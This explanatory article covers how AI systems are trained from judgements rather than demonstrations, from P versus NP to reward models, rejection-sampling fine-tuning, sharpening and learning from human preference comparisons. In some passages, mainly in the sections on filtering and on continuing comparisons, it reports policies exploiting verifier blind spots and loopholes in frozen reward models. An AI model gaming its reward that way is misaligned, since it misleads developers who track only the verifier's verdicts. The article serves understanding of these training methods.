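# Training AI by judging answers: imitation, reward models and the gap between checking and producing

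## Checking an answer and producing one

A finished Sudoku takes about a minute to check. The checker compares the grid with the printed clues and makes sure that no digit appears twice in any row, column or box. Filling in the same grid can take an hour. Several of the main methods for training AI systems depend on answers being easier to check than to produce. A developer who cannot write the best answer to a question, or cannot pay people to write thousands of them, may still be able to judge the answers a model gives, and training can then push the model towards answers the judge accepts. The *generator* is whatever produces an answer, usually the language model in training, and the *verifier* is whatever judges that answer: a person, an ordinary program, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or another trained model.

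### P, NP and certificates

Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many steps a problem takes to solve, gives the most exact account of the difference between checking an answer and producing one. A standard example is the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and a Hamiltonian cycle is a route along those lines that visits every point once and returns to its start. If someone proposes a route through a graph of 20 points, checking it takes a single pass down the list to confirm that all 20 points appear once and that a line joins each point to the next. Trying every possible route would mean going through about 6 × 10¹⁶ of them. Cleverer methods are much faster, but no known method has a running time that stays manageable on every large graph.

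By convention, a problem is "manageable" if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps no greater than a fixed polynomial in the length of the input. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022), the official description of the question for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize, defines P as the class of yes-or-no problems that meet this condition. For an input of n = 100 symbols, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

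NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes-answer has a *certificate*, a piece of evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In symbols, the answer for an input w is yes exactly when R(w, y) holds for some y of polynomial length, where R is the checking procedure. For the Hamiltonian cycle problem, w is the graph and y is the route. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checking procedure can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly.

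The definition of NP requires short, checkable proofs only for yes-answers. A route that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start proves that a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, but nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof for every graph without one. Similarly, a person judging answers may find it easy to confirm that a proposal meets the requirements but much harder to establish that no proposal does.

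Whether P equals NP is an open question, but most complexity theorists believe they differ. That would mean some problems have solutions that are quick to check but, at least in the worst case, slow to find. The question is about yes-or-no problems, but it also applies to finding solutions. Cook's example is satisfiability, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. If we had a fast method for deciding this, we could use it to find the settings by making the first variable true, checking whether the formula is still satisfiable, switching the variable to false if it isn't, and repeating this for each remaining variable.

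How much a verifier helps in producing an answer depends on what it can judge. If a Sudoku checker could tell, after every digit, whether the grid so far still leads to the solution, 729 questions would be enough to solve any puzzle, since there are nine digits to try in each of at most 81 cells. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives a similar result for step-by-step reasoning. When each problem has one reference solution and each step has few options, an efficient checker of single steps can be turned into an efficient generator, and vice versa. A checker that judges only finished answers doesn't provide this guidance along the way, and the same paper gives a case where whole solutions can be checked efficiently but not generated efficiently.

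Cook also writes that a practical proof of P = NP would let a computer find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length, since formal proofs are easy to check. The computer could also design aircraft wings or compose music, to the extent that someone could write an efficient algorithm for recognising a good result. Cook calls writing such an algorithm a fundamental problem in artificial intelligence, and even unlimited skill at search would not solve it.

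It is easy to read too much into P ≠ NP, partly because it is still a conjecture, even after a year of striking results around it. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that a basic form of satisfiability needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the new algorithm is faster than every such exponential but still far from polynomial, and that it gives nothing new for problems like the travelling salesman. A month later Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow judged in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the same blog, that the original question remains far out of reach.

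The P ≠ NP conjecture is also about worst cases. Cook defines running time by the slowest input of each length, and he points out that even if P ≠ NP, a polynomial-time algorithm might work on "most" inputs of every NP problem. Similarly, Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P ≠ NP could coexist with solvers and neural networks that do perfectly well on the problems people care about. A proof of P ≠ NP would therefore not show that writing a good summary or a working program is harder than recognising one.

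### Three meanings of "easier"

When researchers write that checking an answer is easier than producing one, they may mean that checking takes less computation, that it takes less human skill or time, or that a learner needs fewer examples to learn to do it well. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

The computational meaning is the closest to P and NP. P ≠ NP is unproven, but for matrix multiplication in arithmetic circuits there is a proof that producing an answer takes more operations than checking one. An arithmetic circuit is a fixed scheme of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that such a circuit needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n × n matrices, which are tables of numbers. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), by Fortnow's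 co-author on the blog, Bill Gasarch, recounts the result. Checking whether A times B equals a claimed product C takes only on the order of n² operations. The test picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, so it never multiplies two whole matrices. A wrong C passes one test with probability at most one half, and twenty independent tests with probability below one in a million. The gap is modest, growing only as the fourth root of n, and the lower bound does not extend to Boolean circuits, which work on single bits.

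When a person does the checking, the difference between checking and producing lies in the human skill and time each requires. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although a layperson can quickly tell whether it works. The layperson can see whether pages load and photographs appear, but not necessarily whether the site stores passwords safely. Counting a computer's steps does not measure this difference in effort, because it depends on who is checking and what they have available. Wei notes that preparation can widen the gap: an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and with good test cases a programmer can check someone else's code without reading it line by line.

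*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze to illustrate why learning to judge answers can take fewer examples than learning to produce them. Suppose a learner sees pairs of routes, with the better one marked. To learn to score routes, it only needs to see some routes that reach the exit without passing through a wall, each preferred to anything else. To learn to walk the maze, it needs many more examples, enough to settle which direction is best at every cell. Computation has little to do with this difference, because a computer with a map of the maze can find a way out in time roughly proportional to the number of cells. Swamy and colleagues point out that the usual statistical argument for needing fewer examples fails when the scorer and the walker are equally large networks, and that the advantage then depends on something in the training that favours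 simple solutions.

Language models show a similar order when they learn facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on sentences about invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm the right cure before they learned to name it. This may be partly because confirming a cure means choosing between two answers, while naming one means choosing from a whole vocabulary. Davidson and colleagues sensibly treat this factual gap as distinct from the computational one. They also write that for many problems the P-versus-NP distinction makes generating a solution "provably harder" than checking one, which is an overstatement because no one has proved that P and NP differ.

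Checking an answer is sometimes no easier than producing one. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where the obvious way to check a proposed total is to do the addition again. Checking can also be harder. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. People disagree about how often checking is easier than producing for tasks of real interest.

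### From judgements to training

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that answer. Researchers call a model in training a *policy* when they treat it as a rule for assigning these probabilities. The term comes from robotics and game-playing, where the rule assigns probabilities to actions rather than tokens.

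In supervised learning, the simplest way to train a policy, people supply example answers and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. *Reinforcement learning* uses judgements instead, so nobody has to supply a correct answer. The policy produces its own answers, a verifier gives each one a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more probable.

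Training can require far more judgements than people have time to make, so developers often collect a limited number of human judgements and use them to train a *reward model*, which scores any answer. According to Swamy and colleagues, developers usually build one by taking a language model and replacing its final layer, which turns internal numbers into token probabilities, with a layer that outputs a single number. The reward model reads the question and the complete answer together. The model that writes answers (the generator) and the reward model (the verifier) therefore often begin as copies of the same network.

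A verifier can also improve answers without training the generator further. In *best-of-N*, the generator draws N answers to the same question and the verifier keeps the one it scores highest. Suppose a generator answers a question correctly one time in ten, its attempts are independent, and the verifier never makes mistakes. With 20 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and the verifier will pick it out. The gain is much smaller when the verifier makes mistakes, because each extra attempt is also another chance to produce a wrong answer that scores well.

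Both reinforcement learning and best-of-N shift probability towards answers the verifier likes, and it is useful to know how far. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler), which expresses how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q over the same possible answers,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over every answer x. It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as P puts weight on answers that are rare under Q. If a model used to say yes and no equally often, and after training says yes 90% of the time, the divergence of the new policy from the old is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Taken the other way round, from old to new, it is about 0.51, so the order matters. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. The policy then pays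 a price for drifting away from the model it started as.

### Imitation as P, judged success as NP

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) connects these training methods with the complexity classes. It replaces the human supervisor with a polynomial-time algorithm H and assumes that the model in training has unlimited computing power, so that only the supervision limits it.

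If a person H can do a task, a model can learn to imitate H. H answers each question q directly, giving H(q), and the model learns from examples of these answers. This method covers the questions that H can answer unaided, which corresponds to the complexity class P. With enough data and a large enough network, the model can match H, but it can outperform H only by averaging out H's unsystematic errors.

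A person who cannot do a task but can recognise success can still reward a model for succeeding. The model searches for an answer x, and H only judges whether x is good. This method can handle questions of the form "there is an x for which H(q, x) returns yes", which is the form of NP, with the model's answer as the certificate. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. A person may not know how to work the robot's unfamiliar controls, but can see whether it has turned over in the air and landed. Reinforcement learning can then train the model to do more than its supervisor could, but only on tasks where the supervisor can still tell a good result from a bad one. For tasks beyond that, Irving and colleagues add steps in which models argue in front of the judge.

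Irving and colleagues say that these are only analogies, and the analogy fails in two ways. First, the checking procedure in the definition of NP is never wrong, so any x it accepts settles the question. A human judge makes mistakes, and a strong search for answers the judge will accept finds bad answers that the judge wrongly accepts as well as good ones. Second, because the analogy assumes unlimited computing power, the formula requires only that a good answer exists, while a real model has to find one during training. If every answer it tries is equally bad, every answer gets the same reward, and the model learns nothing even from a perfect judge.

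## Imitation: copying demonstrations and copying checked answers

Imitation is supervised learning from examples that people supply. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning, and developers of language models call it supervised fine-tuning. This basic form does not benefit when answers are easier to check than to produce, because a person must produce every example.

### Copying demonstrations

Suppose a developer wants a model to summarise forum posts. She starts by collecting demonstrations, perhaps several thousand posts with a summary that a person wrote for each. For a post x and its summary y, the training algorithm adjusts the model to raise the log-probability of the whole summary,

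log π(y | x) = Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens, and it does this across all the demonstrations. If the three tokens of a very short summary have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the summary as a whole has probability 0.09, and training pushes hardest on the second token. Nobody looks at the summaries the model would have written itself.

A person who can recognise an excellent summary but writes only fair ones contributes only fair demonstrations. Irving and colleagues allow for an exception when errors are unsystematic. If ten writers occasionally get a date wrong, each in a different way, the right date is still the most probable one, so the model can end up more reliable than any of them. But if all ten leave out the same caveat, the model learns to leave it out too.

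Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models on Reddit posts in this way before turning to human judgements. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) points out that the objective also treats serious and trivial errors alike. A model that splits its probability evenly between "Tuesday" and "Thursday", when the post clearly says Tuesday, receives the same loss as one that splits it between "big" and "large". The objective also rewards the model for giving probability to every demonstration, including bad ones.

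Another difficulty arises when the model has to act on its own output. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains it for tasks such as driving. Suppose a learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations its teacher gets into. Its first mistake can put the car somewhere the teacher never went, which the training data don't cover, and the learner may then go wrong at every remaining step. The first mistake can come at any of T steps and lead to up to T more, so the expected total can reach the order of T²ε, compared with about Tε if mistakes didn't lead to others. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the worst-case bound is about 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1.

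Their remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), lets the learner act, records the situations it gets into, and has the teacher name the right action for each. The algorithm adds these examples to the data, retrains and repeats. The extra error then grows in proportion to T rather than T², as long as the teacher could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. It still needs a teacher who can produce the right action in every round. The benefit is less clear for language models because, as Swamy and colleagues note, a model that cannot take back a token gains less from learning to recover.

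### Copying answers that pass a check

The difference between checking and producing starts to matter when the examples come from a model and a verifier chooses among them. The generator writes many answers to each question, the developer throws away those the verifier rejects, and the model learns to imitate the rest. The new model then generates answers for the next round. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, write one round as

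fₜ₊₁ = argmax E[ log f(y | x) · 1{û(x, y) ≥ τ} ],

where fₜ is the current model, which writes the answers y, and the maximum is over candidate models f. The verifier's score is û, and the bracketed term is 1 if that score reaches the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. This is the objective of plain imitation with a switch that turns off the rejected answers.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) described an influential version called *expert iteration* and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The "expert" was a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and used the rules of the game to determine who won each one. A neural network, the "apprentice", learned to imitate the expert's moves. It became about as strong as the search without looking ahead, winning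 87 of 162 games against it.

Anthony and colleagues then used the network to steer the search towards promising moves. The steered search won 97% of its games against the original search, whereas doubling the number of simulations would have won only 56%. It could therefore supply better moves for the network to imitate, and the cycle could repeat. The final player won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion, when both ran 10,000 simulations a move. The training used no human moves, so the player's strength was not limited by any human's skill at Hex. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, used an independently developed version of the same method.

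Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), applied the loop to reasoning in language models. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, ten examples of written-out reasoning and 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer to each question, and they kept the attempts that ended in the correct answer. In each round, they fine-tuned the original GPT-J on those attempts and used the resulting model to generate the next batch. People supplied the answer key and the ten examples, and the model wrote the reasoning it was trained on. The final model scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J trained to give answers directly and 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

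The procedure is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zelikman and colleagues show that wrong attempts then drop out of the formula for improving the policy, just as the filter removes them. The model therefore learns nothing from questions it never gets right, and their training loop stalled once the model stopped solving new ones. To get past this, they showed the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and deleted the hint before training. This helped, but it also trains the model on arguments written to reach an answer it was given.

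Checking only the final answer is a poor test of how the model reached it. Each of the everyday questions had five options, so a random guess passes one time in five. If a model reasons soundly to the right answer on half the questions and guesses on the rest, 60% of its attempts pass, and one in six of the passing attempts is a lucky guess with worthless reasoning.

### What the filter gains and what it copies

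Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are correct and 90 of these pass. Of the 900 wrong answers, 90 also pass. Filtering raises the share of correct answers from 10% to 50%, but half the answers the model learns from would still be wrong. If the verifier accepts only 1% of wrong answers, 9 of them pass, and about 91% of the kept answers are correct. When correct answers are rare, the share of kept answers that are correct depends far more on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers than on how often it rejects correct ones.

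In general, if a share p of the answers is correct, and the verifier accepts a share a of correct answers and b of wrong ones, then the share of correct answers among those kept is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of correct answers per wrong one. Filtering multiplies the odds by a/b. For the first verifier, a/b is 9, so filtering raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1.

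If the new model reproduces the kept answers in the same proportions, and the verifier's errors fall at random, a second round multiplies the odds by 9 again and brings accuracy to 90%. Real verifiers seldom err at random. Suppose instead that the 10% of wrong answers the verifier accepts are all of one kind, such as confident proofs that skip the hard case, and that it accepts this kind every time. The first round gives the same result. In the second round, every wrong answer is of this kind, so the verifier accepts them all while still rejecting a tenth of the correct ones, and accuracy starts to fall.

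| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, if the verifier errs at random | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Correct, if it always accepts the same kind of wrong answer | 10% | 50% | 47% | 45% |

In the second case, the loop has trained the verifier's blind spot into the model, and a developer who tracks only the verifier's verdicts would not notice. The verifier accepts 18% of the original model's answers and 95% of the answers after one round, which looks like a large improvement. The developer could find the problem by checking a sample of the accepted answers with some other method, but could not yet tell the two cases apart after a single round, since both give 50%.

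Song and colleagues give a small example in which a verifier makes both kinds of error. A babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, and a model calculates her pay five times. Three answers give the correct amount, $10. The verifier accepts two of these and rejects the third, although that answer's arithmetic is sound. It also accepts a wrong answer that adds an invented $2 bonus. Filtering raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 67%, but the answer with the bonus goes into the training data.

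### The loop in current training

By 2026 developers used the method, called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, mostly to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues call it standard for that purpose in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026). It often comes before reinforcement learning, so that the policy succeeds enough for rewards to be informative. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on agents that answer questions about weather data, compares the two methods alone and in sequence. Its 4-billion-parameter model passed the filter on 31.7% of attempts and its 27-billion-parameter model on 55.0%. The filter also required the agent to have used the right tool, and kept at most two attempts per question. Such a cap keeps easy questions, which a model passes most often, from filling the training set.

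In other projects the attempts come from a stronger model. *Marathoner* (2026) describes running a large model, Kimi K3, on 53,000 tasks in three agent programs and training a much smaller one on the 40,820 runs that succeeded. In *Fisher-R1* (2026), on statistical testing, a Claude model wrote 4,611 analyses of synthetic data with known answers. The filter kept the 84% that met its criteria, which included reaching the right verdict and, where the analysis gave a p-value, coming within a factor of ten of the true one. Here the student is again copying a demonstrator, but only its successful work. *ActICL* (2026) instead has each model learn from about 4,000 of its own successful attempts.

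Keeping only the attempts that succeed throughout is wasteful on long tasks. If a task has five parts and the generator succeeds at each 70% of the time, only 17% of attempts succeed at all five. *WEFT* (2026) describes a remedy for tasks where every part has its own verifier. When a part fails, the system restores the state from just before it and retries only that part. With three retries allowed per part, the chance of completing all five rises to 96%. Slinko and colleagues train on the good steps from failed attempts at software repairs that must pass tests. A second model judges each step, and the agent sees the bad steps but isn't trained to produce them, so it learns to recover from errors without learning to make them. Discarding the failed runs improved the repair rate by 2.4%, and keeping their good steps improved it by 3.7%.

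Some developers filter with a weaker check than an answer key. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model meant for robots and other physical tasks, the developers sampled four attempts per question between two stages of reinforcement learning and favoured questions on which the attempts agreed. This screens out lucky guesses but not mistakes that the model repeats on all four attempts.

The filter lets through any flaw it does not test for. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), on agents that run continuously, reports that repeated rounds raised correctness on training tasks from 64% to 74% and cut the share of runs with leaked reasoning from 61% to 26%. Needless chatter was harder to remove, because a correct but chatty run still passes, and a filter strict enough to exclude it would leave much less data. *Never Stop Thinking* suggests training on pairs of correct runs, one chatty and one not, which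 would replace the pass-or-fail test with a comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026), which still uses STaR as its baseline, warns that training on filtered answers can damage calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. This is unsurprising, since the training examples are all successes.

### Sharpening: when the model is its own verifier

Sometimes the model acts as its own verifier. It is odd that this can work, because no outside information comes in and self-training cannot create information the model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that this training brings out what the model already contains but rarely puts into its answers. The process, which they call *sharpening*, moves probability towards the answers that the model itself rates highest.

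A single model can be better at judging answers than at writing them. The simplest rating is the probability the model gives to a whole answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, it splits evenly between two endings, so each complete answer has probability 0.30. After B, it chooses one ending 90% of the time, so that answer has probability 0.36, the highest of any. A model that always writes the most likely next token starts with A, so it never produces the B answer. Rating a given answer takes one multiplication per token, but Huang and colleagues show that finding the top-rated answer is NP-hard in the worst case.

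One way to sharpen is best-of-N with the model's own rating as the score, followed by imitation of the winners. Another is reinforcement learning with the model's own log-probability as the reward and β times the KL divergence as the penalty. The ideal result of that training is

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β),

so a smaller β sharpens more. In the example, β = 1 raises the best answer's probability from 36% to 42%, and β = 0.1 raises it to 79%. Once it passes one half, picking the likeliest token at every step is certain to find it. In experiments with seven models and six tasks, Huang and colleagues found that keeping the most probable of 50 answers often beat token-by-token choice, and that fine-tuning on such answers preserved a good part of the benefit in the cases they tried.

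Let y* be the model's top-rated answer to question x. The average of 1/π_base(y* | x) over questions measures how well the model *covers* its best answers. It is about 3 if the best answer has probability 0.36, and a million if it has probability one in a million. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only draws samples and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to this average. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can do better, but only when the family of possible models has enough structure for one answer to give information about others.

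More samples cannot help if the rating is wrong. If a model rates a common misconception highest, sharpening makes it give that misconception more often. Sharpening also stops helping once nearly all the probability sits on the top-rated answers, because every sample then gets much the same rating and there is nothing left to select. Song and colleagues found that the gains from self-checking vanished within a handful of rounds, while the answers grew less varied. An answer key or a proof checker can sustain the gains for longer, because each accepted answer adds information from outside the model.

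### Inferring the goal behind the demonstrations

Demonstrations can also be evidence of what the demonstrator wanted. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour, and ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy that scores well on it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They argued for inferring the reward function because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

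For example, a record of one driver's steering is of little use on another day, when the other cars are in different places. A short list of what the driver cares about, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and preferring the right-hand lane, applies in any traffic. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say they can drive competently but could not confidently write down how to weigh these concerns against each other, so they infer the weights from driving.

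Their method describes each situation s by a list of features φ(s) and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum, R(s) = w · φ(s). The value of a policy then depends only on how much of each feature it accumulates over time, with later steps counting for less. The algorithm measures these totals for the demonstrator and starts from an arbitrary policy. It looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats this until the margin is tiny. Some mixture of the collected policies then nearly matches the demonstrator's totals, so it performs nearly as well as the demonstrator whatever the true weights are.

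Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. A policy had to specify a direction for each of the 16,384 cells, while the reward consisted of 64 numbers, one per block of cells, most of them zero. Their method came close to the demonstrator's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than direct copying needed. In a driving simulator, it learned each of five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration, including one in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible.

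An algorithm can perform nearly as well as the demonstrator without finding the right reward, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell therefore prefer rewards that separate the demonstrated policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. This is a sensible convention, but it is not evidence of what the demonstrator wanted. The choice of reward matters most in new conditions, where two rewards that led to the same behaviour before can lead to different behaviour.

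Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that any such inference needs a model of how people's behaviour follows from their preferences, and that the true relationship is very complicated. A driver who clips a kerb may have been careless or avoiding a cat. An algorithm that assumes all behaviour is optimal must conclude that the driver had a reason to hit the kerb, and more recordings of equally careless driving will only strengthen that conclusion.

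## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from demonstrations, so it still needs someone who can do the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. In its best-known example, a person teaches Hopper, a simulated robot consisting of a single jointed leg, to do a backflip by choosing the better of two short clips. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares such a teacher to a sports coach, whose feedback helps athletes do things the coach cannot do.

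A programmer could instead write a formula that scores backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers spent two hours on a formula that rewards backward rotation, with bonuses for things like height. The robot trained with it flipped, but less elegantly than the robot trained with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

### Three processes at once

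The method trains a policy and a reward model, which here scores each moment of behaviour instead of a finished answer. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers that the two can't be compared.
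3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far. (For Atari games, it used only the latest 3,000.)

People judge only a tiny part of what the policy does, and the reward model scores the rest. A training run on an Atari game lasted 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second. The 5,500 pairs of clips that people compared for each game contain about 275,000 steps, or roughly 0.55% of the total.

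### From choices to numbers

The reward model has to output a number for every step, but the person only chooses between clips. Christiano and colleagues connect the two with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards summed over each clip. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives the probability that the person prefers clip 1 as

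P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the sums are 3 and 2, the probability is about 0.73. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. The difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. It minimises the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1) ],

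where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are one half, and the system discards pairs that the person could not compare. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2, so training reacts more strongly to a surprising choice. A single choice doesn't reveal which moment in the clip made it better. The reward model has to work that out from many comparisons.

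People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. If the sums are 10 and 0, the formula gives the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so choosing it by mistake would add about 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time. The probability in the first example becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71. Every choice now has a probability of at least 5%, so a mistake can add at most about 3 to the loss.

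The comparisons determine only differences in reward. Sums of 1,003 and 1,002 give the same probability, 0.73, as sums of 3 and 2, so we can't tell from the rewards whether two clips are both good or both terrible. The size of a difference reflects how consistently people choose the better clip. A difference of 2 instead of 1 would mean they pick it 88% of the time. Before training the policy, Christiano and colleagues shift and rescale the rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread.

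The choice of zero would matter if the policy could end an episode early. The policy would get more total reward by prolonging the episode if every step had a positive reward, and by ending it quickly if every step had a negative one. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks because the endings gave away information about the goal, and this also made the choice of zero harmless.

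### Which clips to show

A person's time is limited, so it seems sensible to ask about the pairs whose answers would improve the reward model most. Christiano and colleagues train three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and average their normalised outputs. The system draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and shows the person those on which the three models disagree most. Suppose the models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the person prefers clip 1. An answer would show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three give 0.5, the clips may simply be about equally good, and an answer would improve the models little.

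Choosing queries by disagreement has not worked reliably. Christiano and colleagues found that it made performance worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, wrote that it had helped on around three quarters of the tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up by several of Christiano's co-authors, found that it did no better than random choice and slowed training, so they dropped it.

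The results for language models are no better. Gleave and Irving trained reward models on 4,096 comparisons of summaries, and none of their methods for choosing the comparisons clearly beat random choice. Disagreement between the models was weakly related to their errors, with a correlation of 0.36 at best. They suspect the models were too alike because all of them started as copies of the same language model.

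Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a different selection rule on newer models, training the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their rule favoured questions on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs of answers that the policy rated very differently. The rule did almost no better than random choice and took about 20 times as long per round. It did help the weakest model, Gemma-2B, avoid occasional collapses in its general abilities during training. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters and AI judges supplied the comparisons, so the result may not carry over to larger models or human raters.

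### Why the comparisons have to continue

As the policy changes during training, it soon does things it never did at the start. Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of collecting all the comparisons at the beginning. In Pong, a simple table tennis video game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain that the reward model then has to estimate the reward in situations nobody has judged. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns to seek those situations out.

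DAgger solves a similar problem for imitation by asking the teacher for the right action in situations the learner has got into. With comparisons, the person only has to judge what the policy did. Christiano and colleagues spread the comparisons over the whole training run but ask for them less often as it goes on. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, and the rate of requests had halved by the time the policy had taken 2 million steps.

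Freezing a reward model is risky, even if it came from a successful run. Ibarz and colleagues trained new policies against frozen models of this kind, and performance was much worse in three of nine games because the policies found loopholes in the learned reward. When people kept comparing clips during training, they could mark down the bad behaviour as soon as it appeared.

### What the experiments found

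Most experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, which Christiano and colleagues hid from the policy and used to measure the results. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, at 3 to 5 seconds a pair. This took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. In other runs, a program replaced the contractors and always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

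On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, but on one task, a walking robot called Ant, they were clearly better than the program's, apparently because people had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

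The results on seven Atari games were more mixed:

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | The program's comparisons matched or came close to training on the real score, even with 3,300 of them |
| Seaquest | The program's comparisons eventually came near that level, but more slowly |
| Q*bert | The same with the program's comparisons, but with human ones the policy never got past the first level |
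| Space Invaders, Breakout | The policy improved a lot with the program's comparisons but never matched training on the real score |
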